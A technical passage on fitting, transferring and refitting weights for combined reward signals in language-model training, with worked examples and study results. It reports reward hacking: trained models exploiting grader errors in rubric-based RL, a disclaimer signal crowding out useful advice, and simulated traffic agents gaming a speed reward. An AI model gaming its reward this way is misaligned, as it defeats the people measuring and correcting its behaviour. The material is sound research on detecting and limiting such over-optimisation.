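**Using fewer signals** takes almost no effort, and the loss in agreement is often small. In the cross-validated fits by Roy and colleagues, the AgentEval method used four criteria written from a task description, without preference data, while the AutoRule method extracted 19 to 33 rules from preference data. The four criteria predicted choices better than the rules on two datasets and worse on the other two, and the difference never exceeded 2.7 points. The best reasons to drop a signal are that it is redundant or irrelevant to the policy. If the team uses the labels to decide which signals to drop, it should repeat that step inside the cross-validation.

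The team can **constrain the signs** by deciding which signals should raise the reward before looking at the labels, then requiring their weights to be non-negative. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.943, this would prevent the wrong sign that occurred in a third of the fits. It would also hide a real preference the team didn't expect, such as raters disliking detail, so the unconstrained weights are worth checking first.

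**Shrinking towards equal weights.** If the fit in the same example gave weights of 0.75 and −0.15, and the default is 0.3 for each, a ridge penalty of λ = 20 with 100 ratings would change them to 0.40 and 0.20. The penalty removes 78% of the difference between the weights because the data barely determine it. If the signals were uncorrelated, the same penalty would remove only 17% of any departure from the default. Shrinkage is the best general remedy here because it mainly corrects the parts of the fit that have little evidence behind them.

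To **average over resamples**, the team refits the weights on many random samples of prompts and takes their mean. The result is still a single weighted sum, so using it takes no extra compute. For a plain regression, averaging gains little because the result is close to the original fit. It helps more when small changes in the data cause large jumps in the weights, for example when the procedure selects five signals out of 30.

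**Collecting more labels** is the most expensive remedy because it takes human time, but it is the only one that adds evidence about what people want. If the problem is that two signals are correlated, the new pairs should be ones where those signals disagree.

### When to keep equal weights

A reasonable default is to put the signals on one scale, check their directions, merge any that are nearly identical, and start with equal weights. If the sum corrects an existing reward model, the sum's overall size still has to be set, as OpenAI's experiments with hand-set weights showed. Fitted weights should replace the default only if they beat it on held-out prompts by more than chance would explain.

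Among the held-out pairs on which the two rewards pick different winners, let b be the number that the fitted weights get right and c the number that equal weights get right. A simple rule is to switch if

b − c > 2·√(b + c)

Suppose the fitted and equal weights disagree on 40 of 300 held-out pairs. To justify switching, the fitted weights must be right on at least 12.6 more of those pairs than the equal weights, so a result of 27 to 13 is enough and 24 to 16 is not. The team should also keep equal weights if randomly reassigned weights do as well as the fitted ones, or if the gain disappears when the team removes one type of prompt.

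The rule is deliberately cautious. If the fitted weights' true accuracy on such disagreements were 60%, a sample of 40 would be enough to show that they beat equal weights only about one time in five. A result like 24 to 16 is therefore a reason to shrink the weights strongly towards equal values or to label more disagreements, but it is not evidence that equal weights are better.

Signals for rare but serious harm are an exception, because ordinary pairs contain too few cases of such harm to test either set of weights. The team should set the weights on these signals by policy and test them on a collection of serious failures.

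## Checking the weights on new prompts and tasks

Held-out agreement shows how well fitted weights do on new prompts of the same kinds as those in the gold set. But a chatbot attracts new users, and developers reuse a reward for products that the original raters never saw. Weights that pass every test for overfitting can still fail there because the mix of prompts has changed, because a signal has become less accurate, or because people want different things. (Training also changes the responses that a reward has to rank, which is a separate problem.)

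### Why weights fail on new prompts

Sometimes only the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a combined reward agrees with people on 90% of pairs from factual questions and 70% of pairs from creative writing. If factual questions make up 80% of the gold set and the rest is creative writing, overall agreement is 86%. In a writing app where factual questions make up only 30%, overall agreement falls to 76%, even though agreement on each type of prompt is unchanged. The best weights may change too, because a single set of weights is a compromise between prompt types and should favour the most common ones. A team can detect this shift without new human labels by sorting old and new prompts into types and comparing the shares.

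A signal can also become less accurate. Suppose a fact-checking grader is right 90% of the time on general questions but only 60% of the time on questions about Norwegian tax law. By the log-odds formula for independent graders, its weight should fall from 2.20 to 0.41, even though people value accuracy as much as before. Some of these failures show up without human labels, for instance when the scores bunch at one value or repeated calls to the grader disagree. To find a grader that is consistently wrong, however, people have to check the facts in a sample of responses, though they don't have to compare whole responses.

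Editing a grader's instructions can change its signal even when the prompts and responses stay the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave safety graders reworded policies that three annotators had certified as equivalent to the original. With four small grader models, rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the changes between identical runs. A larger model showed no such excess. Rescoring a fixed set of old responses after every edit is an easy way to find this drift without human labels.

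Finally, people may have different priorities in the new setting. A user who asks about drug interactions may want detail and warnings, while one who asks for opening hours may find them annoying. Every signal could be accurate and have the same distribution in both settings, so only human judgments from the new setting can reveal the difference, not a comparison of scores.

Cao and colleagues found a reversal like this between public datasets. The more verbose response was preferred in 79% of usable comparisons in the Nectar dataset, but in only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. The response with the more correct final answer won more than half the time in all 17 datasets. However, AI models supplied Nectar's labels, and PPE Best-of-K includes comparisons decided by correctness, so the reversal doesn't show that two groups of people disagree about length. How the datasets' builders chose the pairs also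 contributed to the reversal.

In a small but more relevant study, seven people judged 21 pairs of responses, picked because language models disagreed about them. Two raters agreed 92.8% of the time on which response had more of a given quality, but only 57.6% of the time on which was better overall. At least on these pairs, people mostly agreed on how the responses differed but gave the qualities different weights.

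### Sharing weights across 69 writing tasks

The most detailed test of whether fitted weights transfer comes from online retail. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,861 requests from 69 writing tasks in 13 categories, including product descriptions, customer-service replies and delivery messages. The signals are scores from 0 to 10 on 37 abilities, such as keeping to a length limit, staying within the evidence and showing empathy. About 15 abilities apply to a typical task. For most abilities, the score is the average from three grader models, and code checks the rest. People who work in retail compared the responses.

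The team fitted non-negative weights at three levels, using the squared hinge loss with a margin of 1. The three steps minimise:

- Global weights: the total loss over all pairs
- Category weights: the same sum over the category's pairs, plus λ·‖w − global weights‖²
- Task weights: the same sum over the task's pairs, plus μ·‖w − category weights‖²

This is shrinkage with a different default for each task. If a task's pairs never differ on an ability, the penalty leaves that ability's weight at the category's value. In 81 of the 1,069 combinations of task and ability, no pair differed by more than half a point.

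For known tasks, the team used five-fold cross-validation and kept all responses to one request in the same fold. For unseen tasks, it left out every pair from one task, fitted the weights on the others, tested them on the missing task, and repeated this for 68 tasks. (The remaining task was the only one in its category.)

| Weights | Agreement, known tasks | Agreement, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
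| Equal | 82.52% | 82.59% |
| Global | 85.15% | 84.64% |
| Category | 87.09% | 84.84% |
| Task | 88.96% | not applicable |

On unseen tasks, the global weights beat equal weights by 2.05 points, with a 95% interval of 1.16 to 2.95. The category weights added another 0.2 points, which is within the noise. A team that looked only at the known tasks would expect 89% agreement on a new task and get about 85%. The priorities that all the tasks share transferred well, but they account for only about a third of the gain from fitting. The rest came from priorities specific to a category or task. For example, format had the largest share of the weight in food delivery recommendations, and content had the largest share in customer service.

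Liang and colleagues also refitted the weights with fewer labels, which is more relevant to a small gold set:

| Pairs per task | Each task fitted alone | Global weights | Task weights with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 78.45% | 83.45% | 84.04% |
| 21 | 80.41% | 84.50% | 85.36% |
| 52 | 84.00% | 85.11% | 86.62% |
| 105 | 85.99% | 85.06% | 87.26% |

With 11 or 21 pairs per task, fitting each task alone did worse than equal weights. Sharing across tasks corrected this, but with 11 pairs per task it was only 0.6 points better than using the global weights for every task. The global fit in the top row used about 750 pairs in total, or 20 for each of the 37 weights, and beat equal weights by just under a point. Somewhere between 52 and 105 pairs per task, a task's own labels became a better guide than labels from the other tasks.

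The full dataset has 18,780 pairs, many more than most gold sets. It includes only pairs on which all the annotators agreed, which makes every method look better than it would on ordinary requests. On the 39,321 pairs with a majority verdict, the task weights matched 77.31% of verdicts and equal weights matched 72.71%. The gain from fitting shrank from 6.4 to 4.6 points but remained clear. Leaving out the disputed pairs did little harm to the fit. Global weights matched 75.11% of majority verdicts when fitted to unanimous pairs and 75.23% when fitted to majority verdicts.

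The team tried 64 combinations of λ and μ and chose λ = 0 and μ = 0.03 based on agreement on the same folds it reports. This probably inflates the results only slightly. With λ at 0, agreement ranged from 86.77% to 88.96% across the values of μ, so even the worst value beat equal weights by more than 4 points. Changing λ with μ fixed moved agreement by 0.14 points, and changing the margin in a similar test moved it by 0.05 points. Counting ties as errors may matter more than how λ and μ were chosen, because equal weights on coarse scores produce ties more often than irregular fitted weights do.

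The unseen tasks were also not entirely new, because the team had drawn up the list of abilities from all 69 tasks, including whichever one it later left out, and had decided which abilities applied to each. For a truly new task, an important signal might be missing. The study also tested how well the weights score existing responses, but did not train a model with those weights.

### The same comparison with other methods

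Liang and colleagues reproduced four earlier methods on the known tasks, running each first with its own signals and then with the scores on the 37 abilities. HD-Eval, the only one of the four new to this report, splits broad criteria into finer ones before fitting.

| Method | With its own signals | With the ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMetrics | 74.06% | 86.44% |
| MetaMetrics | 75.58% | 86.46% |
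| HD-Eval | 82.41% | 86.24% |
| LLM-Rubric | 86.34% | 86.91% |

With their own signals, AutoMetrics and MetaMetrics fell well below the 82.52% agreement for equal weights, but the equal weights were applied to better signals. MetaMetrics could use only seven general reward models because its other metrics need a reference text, and AutoMetrics used a single grader model. When given the ability scores, all four methods beat equal weights by about 4 points. AutoMetrics did so only without its usual step of keeping just the five signals with the largest weights. Including that step lowered its agreement to 81.00%.

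The quality of the signals mattered at least as much as the weights. With one grader instead of the average of three, the task weights reached only 80.6% to 83.1%, about the same as equal weights on the averaged scores. A team moving to a new task may therefore gain as much from adding a second and third grader, which takes no human time, as from collecting labels for that task.

### Transfer in safety and general chat

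The closest test in safety research is of *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a system that classifies prompts. A language model lists the harms and benefits that could follow from answering a request, with the likelihood and severity of each, and a formula with 28 weights turns the list into a harmfulness score. The team fitted the weights to 500 prompts, half of them harmful, from the synthetic dataset WildJailbreak, then applied them unchanged to other benchmarks.

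The system had an F1 score of 88.8 on new WildJailbreak prompts. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that the system flags. On WildGuardTest, a different dataset, the score was 90.9 for ordinary prompts and 79.6 for prompts disguised to get past safety rules. The weights therefore seem to have transferred well to ordinary prompts.

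The other benchmarks are less informative because they contain only harmful prompts, so a system that flagged everything would get a perfect score. On the largest, SORRY-Bench, an F1 of 75.4 means the system caught about 60% of the prompts. Some of the prompts it missed were written in simple ciphers. New weights can't fix these misses, because the model can't list the harms of a request it can't decipher.

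Without a comparison with equal weights, it is hard to tell how much fitting the weights helped. The individual weights also look doubtful. Defamation got the highest weight of 16 kinds of harmful action, above harm to children. Few safety teams would choose that order, and it may reflect the 500 prompts more than anyone's considered view.

Fitted corrections to graders have transferred less well. In preliminary tests, *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) moved corrections between seven benchmarks with five-point scales. The transferred corrections improved on the raw grader, but their average error was 0.850, compared with 0.473 for corrections fitted on the benchmark itself. A method that only recalibrates the grader's output probabilities transferred better, with an error of 0.732. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested probes, small models that predict which response is better from a grader's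 internal activations. Probes fitted without any data from the test benchmark beat the grader's own verdict on only one of eight benchmarks. A combined reward usually has far fewer inputs than a probe, so it is less able to fit the quirks of one dataset.

Nobody seems to have tested safety rewards directly by fitting the weights on one dataset, freezing them, and comparing them with equal weights on another. Cao and colleagues had suitable data to do this for general chat, but they fitted separate weights for each of their 17 datasets. The good result on retail writing is therefore weak evidence about refusals, where the same signal can need a positive weight on some prompts and a negative weight on others.

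### Leaving out whole tasks

A team can run a transfer test on its own gold set before the prompts change. Suppose it has 600 pairs, 100 from each of six sources, such as coding, medical questions and small talk. The team fits the weights on five sources, tests them on the sixth, and repeats this until each source has been held out once. It should choose the penalty using only the five training sources, as in nested cross-validation. If agreement is 85%, each test has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a single bad result is weak evidence. But it would be worrying if the fitted weights did worse than equal weights on four or five of the six sources.

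If fitted weights beat equal weights on random splits but not on left-out sources, they probably fit patterns specific to particular sources. They may still be the best choice for those sources, but equal weights are safer for anything new. The same check works with groups other than topics. A team that expects to add languages should leave out one language at a time, and a team that expects new users should leave out groups of raters. To get a confidence interval for the average, either team should resample whole groups, as the retail study did with tasks.

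### Comparing the signals on old and new prompts

When new prompts arrive, the team can generate responses to a few hundred of them and score the responses automatically. For each signal, it should compare the mean, the spread and the share of missing scores with those in the gold set. It should also check how often the signal differs between two responses to the same prompt, since only those differences affect the ranking.

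The relationships between signals can change even when each signal looks normal on its own. For example, detail and correctness might rise together on factual questions but not in fiction, so a weight on detail would no longer indirectly reward correctness. One way to catch this is to train a small classifier to tell old pairs from new ones using only the differences in signals within each pair. If the classifier is right about half the time on equal numbers of old and new pairs, there is no obvious shift. If it is right 90% of the time, the features it relies on show where to look. This test can't settle whether the weights still work, because a large shift can be harmless and people's priorities can change without the signals changing.

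### Importance weighting

If the mix of prompts has changed, the team can adjust the fit without new labels. Importance weighting multiplies each pair's loss by

(share of this kind of prompt in the new mix) / (its share in the gold set)

Suppose 30 of 300 gold pairs are about medicine, but half the new prompts are. Matching the new mix means counting each medical pair 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and every other pair 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. Applying the same factors to held-out pairs gives an estimate of agreement on the new mix. If the prompts aren't categorized, the factors can come from a classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a prompt probability q of being new, that prompt's factor is q/(1 − q).

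The adjusted fit relies heavily on a few pairs. A common measure of how much data is left is the effective sample size,

(sum of the factors)² / (sum of the squared factors)

In the example, the effective sample size is 108, so the 300 pairs are about as informative as 108 pairs from the new mix. If only three of the 300 pairs were medical, each would count 50 times and the effective sample size would be 12, so one careless label could change the reward weights.

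Reweighting can't help if the gold set has no medical pairs, because their factor would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. The remaining pairs all get the same factor, so the fit returns the old weights. Using a classifier can hide this problem, because it may give large factors to the most similar prompts, such as questions about exercise. The fit then appears to cover medicine when it only covers fitness. The only real solution is to label some medical pairs.

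Importance weighting is also unnecessary if the same weights are right for every kind of prompt, because the ordinary fit already estimates those weights and the factors only add noise. It helps when the best weights differ between kinds of prompt and one set must be used for all of them. It can't correct for a change in priorities on the same kinds of prompt, because each kind's share of the prompts, and therefore its factor, stays the same.

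### Relabelling a sample and shrinking toward the old weights

The next step is to have people judge a small random sample from the new setting. If agreement was 85% before, 100 new pairs are usually enough to detect a fall to 75% but not one to 82%. Agreement may fall because the new pairs are harder, even if the weights are still right. In the retail study, agreement dropped by about 10 points with both equal and fitted weights when the test included disputed pairs. It therefore helps to have two people judge some of the pairs and to compare the old weights with equal weights on the same sample.

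The raters should also label a few individual signals, such as whether each answer is correct. If the grader's scores don't match these labels, the grader needs fixing before anyone refits the weights. If the scores match but the old weights still favor the wrong responses, the likely cause is a change in priorities or a quality that no signal measures.

A small sample is rarely enough to fit the weights from scratch. When Cao and colleagues fitted 87 weights to 32 labels per dataset, the result was worse than the grader's own overall verdict for two of four grader models. With 128 labels, it was better for all four. With fewer than 128, it is better to use a ridge penalty that pulls the new weights toward the old ones, so that the new labels are needed only to estimate the change.

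For least squares with independent z-scored signals, the best size for the penalty is

λ = σ²/τ²

where σ² is the noise variance of the ratings and τ is the typical difference between the old weights and the best new ones. Suppose there are eight signals, σ² is 1 and τ is 0.2, so λ is 25. Keeping the old weights adds a squared error of 8 × 0.2² = 0.32. Fitting from scratch to 50 new ratings adds about 8/50 = 0.16, and shrinking toward the old weights adds about 8/(50 + 25) = 0.11.

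The team can't know τ for a new task, but it can estimate τ from the old tasks. It treats each old task as new in turn, fits the weights to 50 of that task's ratings with several penalties, and picks the penalty that works best on the task's other ratings. The best amount of shrinkage falls as the number of labels grows. In the retail study, the best values of λ and μ were both 3 with 11 pairs per task, but with 105 pairs the best λ was 1 and the best μ was 0.3.

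Shrinkage toward old weights works badly for a signal whose direction has reversed. If verbosity had a weight of +0.3 and should now have −0.3, 25 new ratings with λ = 25 would on average give a weight of 0. When there is good reason to expect a reversal, zero is a better shrinkage target for that signal. If the same reward is still used on the old prompts, it needs separate weights for the old and new prompts.

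Sometimes it is better to change a signal than its weight. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) studied robots that should stay away from a stove only when it is hot. They learned a distance signal that takes heat into account, instead of fitting new weights for each temperature. To learn it, they asked people in which of two situations the robot better respected the distance from the stove. With simulated users, rewards built on such signals needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, not counting the questions used to learn the signals.

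A chatbot's reward could use the same idea. The check "cites sources" should have a high weight on medical questions and almost none on birthday poems. Changing it to "cites sources where the request calls for them" might let one weight work for both, if the grader can identify those requests.

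## Training a model on the fitted reward and refitting

Fitted weights can rank a fixed set of responses almost perfectly and still train a bad model. A gold set of preference pairs records how people rank the responses that the original model usually writes. Training pushes the model towards whatever responses score highest, and these may be so unusual that the gold set contains hardly any like them. If people dislike these responses, the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

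Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a fixed reward model in place of people and trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels. Many later experiments copy this design.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an imperfect reward as α·q + (1 − α)·s, where q is the probability that a response is acceptable, s is a feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. Training raises the total, but may do so mostly by increasing s.

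### A disclaimer that takes over

Suppose a health chatbot's reward has two signals, both between 0 and 1: usefulness, and a check for "advises the user to see a professional". The correct weights are 2 and 0.5. But in the gold set, disclaimers mostly appeared in careful answers that people liked for other reasons, so the fit gave the disclaimer check a weight of 2. The original model writes three kinds of response (the figures are invented):

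| Response | Share | Usefulness | Disclaimer check | Fitted reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, no disclaimer | 80% | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Full answer, short disclaimer | 19% | 0.85 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Mostly warnings | 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The fitted reward is wrong only about the last kind of response. Of 300 random pairs, about six compare such a response with one of another kind, so held-out agreement could be as high as 98%.

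Training multiplies each share by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), so a smaller KL penalty β means harder training:

| β | Mostly warnings | Average usefulness | Average disclaimer score | Fitted reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.89 | 0.12 | 2.02 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.87 | 0.27 | 2.28 | 1.87 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.62 | 2.89 | 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 28% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
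| 0.02 | 89% | 0.54 | 0.95 | 2.99 | 1.56 |

Training on the wrong weights helps at first because the model adds short disclaimers to full answers, but then the warnings displace the advice. The fitted reward rises in every row, so it doesn't reveal this problem. With the correct weight of 0.5, the mostly-warnings response would score lowest of the three, and the model would almost never produce it.

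Something similar happened when Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a chatbot on a learned harmlessness reward (*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, 2024). The chatbot often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist, whatever they had asked.

### Compositional preference models

A weighted sum of readable signals may be harder to exploit than an ordinary reward model because it has few parameters. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* by fitting a penalised logistic regression to preference pairs. A language model scored each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and bias, and response length was the fourteenth feature.

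The team used 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, far more than a small gold set would contain. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an assistant, and SHP contains replies to questions in online forums. The baseline was an ordinary preference model, a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the same pairs to output a single score.

The team used best-of-n selection rather than reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes n responses to a prompt and the one with the highest reward is selected. For the win rates below, Claude 2 compared the best of 16 responses with a random one from the same 16. For the rank correlations, a reward model trained on a larger dataset supplied the labels in place of people. The correlation shows whether this reward model's average score rose along with the fitted score as n increased.

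| Reward | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, GPT-3.5 as grader | 81.0% | 67.2% | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Weighted sum, Flan-T5 as grader | 74.2% | 58.0% | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Ordinary preference model | 58.8% | 56.4% | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The weighted sums were clearly harder to over-optimise, though the first row looks a little better than it should because the team tested that version only up to n = 16 and the others up to 256. The weighted sums were also more stable: two sums fitted to separate data gave consistent scores once each had more than about 500 pairs, or 36 per weight, while ordinary preference models were inconsistent with so little data.

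The fitted weights are less clearly responsible for the higher win rates. With Flan-T5 as the grader, the helpfulness score alone won 70.7% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, so the other 13 features and the fit added only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the lead over the ordinary preference model came from asking Flan-T5 to rate helpfulness. On SHP, the Flan-T5 version's lead of 1.6 points is also within the margin of error. An ordinary preference model trained on more data reached 82.9% on HH-RLHF, about the same as the best weighted sum.

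Best-of-n selection is also a mild test, because it can only choose among responses the original model writes. If one response in 1,000 exploits the reward, there is a 1.6% chance that 16 samples include one. Reinforcement learning can make that same response the model's usual answer. By the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, best-of-256 selection moves the model's output by a KL divergence of about 4.5. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the worst collapse only beyond a KL divergence of about 200. The gap is very large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because selection and reinforcement learning change the output in different ways.

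### Later tests with reinforcement learning

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with reinforcement learning and with weights fitted to human judgments. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) comes fairly close. It builds a reward from interpretable features such as length, repetition and relevance, trains a model on it, and checks whether a separate reward model's score rises too.

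The most informative later study is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A grader model judged whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria met. The weights came with the rubrics, not from a regression on human judgments.

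The team tracked over-optimisation by taking the criteria that the grader marked as newly satisfied and measuring the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

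A good grader solved only part of the problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including content, and every criterion in the data had a positive weight, which created an incentive to include as much as possible.

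This weakens the case for using weighted sums to protect against exploitation. Having few parameters stops a reward from fitting noise in the labels, but doesn't stop a model from exploiting a grader's mistakes or the omission of a quality from the sum. A regression on overall human judgments might have given some of those criteria less weight, but the study didn't test that.

### What wrong weights do to behaviour

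In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately wrong rewards in four simulations: traffic control, a pandemic, an Atari game and insulin dosing. Four of the rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights, and the other five measured the wrong thing or covered too narrow an area. Agents with larger neural networks had lower true performance in one of the four cases with wrong weights and in four of the other five.

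Wrong weights seem less dangerous than wrong signals, though nine cases are too few to be sure. The count also understates the harm from wrong weights. The Atari reward with a wrong weight counts as harmless because larger agents did no worse, but training an agent on it for longer eventually lowered the agent's true score.

The wrong reward had a strong positive correlation with the true one in most cases, including some where agents exploited the wrong reward, so the correlation was a poor guide to safety. In one traffic simulation, the agent was supposed to shorten commutes but was rewarded for average speed. Agents with small networks let cars merge onto the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars, which kept the other cars moving fast.

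Moderate changes in a weight sometimes have almost no effect on a language model. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems with one reward for the right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Brevity was much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learned it first at all the higher weights. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, hand-set and fitted weights gave similar overall scores but very different styles of refusal.

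Some direct evidence also suggests that matching human preferences leads to better training. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game. Everyone could see how the current weights scored pairs of recorded flights that an expert had compared. Six also saw a number measuring how well the weights agreed with the expert. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the others. With so few participants, the size of the gain is very uncertain, and landing a simulated spacecraft is very different from writing prose.

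### Changing the form of the sum

In a weighted sum, a very high score on one signal can offset a poor score on another. Wang and colleagues give an example with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Response A has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each quality, while response B has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. In log-odds, the scale of Bradley–Terry rewards, A scores 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 and B scores −0.2 + 4.6 = 4.4. Training therefore treats them as equally good, although B is worse than the reference on one quality.

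Their remedy is to transform each reward before adding:

u = log σ(r1 − ref1) + log σ(r2 − ref2)

Here σ is the logistic function and ref is the reward of a response that is good enough. Each term is the log probability that a response beats the reference on one quality. If the two judgments are independent, the sum is the log probability that it beats the reference on both. That probability is 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so with β = 1 training now favours A by a factor of 1.8.

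The transform also flattens out at high scores. Suppose one version of a response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Training on the raw reward increases the better version's probability relative to the other by a factor of 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed reward.

A chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless did better with the sum of the transformed rewards than with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards, at every strength of training. The judge was another model trained on the same preference data as the rewards, so it may share some of their biases. In a separate test with the harmlessness reward alone, transforming the reward also made the chatbot advise users to consult a professional less often.

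A simple cap can have a similar effect. In the disclaimer example, even with the wrong weight of 2, capping the check at 0.6 would lower the mostly-warnings response from 3.0 to 2.2, below the 2.9 for a full answer with a short disclaimer. Caps and transforms work best when applied before fitting, because the regression can then adjust the weights to them.

Hard constraints are stricter. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on two rewards for dialogue, one for matching the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent. An average of other automatic measures served as the true quality. As either reward rose, quality improved up to a certain point and then fell. The team used these turning points as targets and adjusted the weights during training:

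new weight = old weight + step size × (target − current average reward)

While a reward is below its target, its weight grows. Once the reward passes the target, the weight shrinks and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. The rest of the objective keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

This worked better than the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. The fixed weights also suited only one length of training, a weakness shared by weights fitted to a gold set. When the team trained three times as long, the constrained version held up better. However, setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse, and finding the right targets requires repeated measurements of true quality, which for a chatbot means more human judgments.

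A third option is to count one signal only if another is good enough. Liu and colleagues gave the reward for brevity only to correct answers. With their own training algorithm, accuracy on the competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now had a steady, predictable effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics. It groups the criteria into dimensions and requires all the checks in a dimension to hold.

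### Normalisation during training

Some training algorithms change the weights without anyone intending it. GRPO normalises only the combined reward within each group of responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, GDPO, standardises each signal separately within the group:

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k)

It then adds the weighted results and normalises the sums again across the whole batch. The effective weight on a signal is therefore w_k divided by that signal's standard deviation in the group.

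Suppose the fitted weights are 2 for usefulness and 0.5 for a disclaimer check, a ratio of 4 to 1. In one group of responses, usefulness has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the disclaimer check has 0.4. GRPO keeps the ratio at 4 to 1 because it divides the whole weighted sum by one standard deviation. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so the effective weights are 2/0.1 = 20 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, a ratio of 16 to 1. If 15 of 16 responses in another group contain a full disclaimer, the check's standard deviation is 0.24, and the ratio is about 10 to 1 if usefulness still has a standard deviation of 0.1. Under GDPO, the trade-off therefore differs between prompts and changes as the model learns.

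*Decomposer* (2026), which used GDPO to train a model to turn music into code, cites the risk that high-variance signals dominate a plain sum. That risk is smaller when the weights are fitted to the signals in their original units, because the regression already accounts for how much each signal varies.

GDPO does have advantages over GRPO. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO reinforces the better response equally whether it passes one more check than the other or two more, while GDPO reinforces it twice as strongly when it passes two more. In training a small model to use software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Code computed the rewards, without human judgments.

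A team that wants to keep its fitted trade-offs can add up the weighted signals and give the algorithm a single reward. If it would rather normalise each signal separately, it can multiply each fitted weight by that signal's typical standard deviation within a group. In the first group above, this gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so equal weights in GDPO would reproduce the fitted ratio of 4 to 1. The adjusted weights are only right on average, and the team should recompute the standard deviations as the model changes.

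### The refitting loop

The most reliable protection against over-optimisation is to ask people about the trained model's responses and fit the weights again:

1. Fit the weights to the gold set of overall judgments.
2. Train briefly, and save several versions of the model along the way.
3. Have people compare fresh responses from the trained model with each other and with the original model's responses to the same prompts.
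4. Have people check individual signals on some of these responses, especially the signals whose scores rose most.
5. Refit the weights, repair a grader or add a missing signal, then train again.
6. Stop when people no longer prefer the new model to the previous one on held-out prompts.

Fresh responses are useful because they contain the cases that the first gold set lacked. In the disclaimer example, about 2% of the original model's pairs compare a mostly-warnings response with something else, and this rises to 40% after training with β = 0.05. So a hundred new pairs would contain about 40 that can correct the weight, instead of two.

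Wolf and colleagues tested several versions of such a loop. They ran four rounds with a small language model, collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round, and again used a large reward model instead of people to label them. Refitting on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original model in every round was safest, because a model that had already over-optimised was hard to repair with further training. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

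Their reward was a neural network, so the results may not carry over exactly. A sum with 20 weights needs fewer new labels but is less able to fit both the old and new responses. If the pooled weights still misorder the fresh pairs, the team can give those pairs more weight in the regression. The misordering may also mean that the sum needs a cap or another signal.

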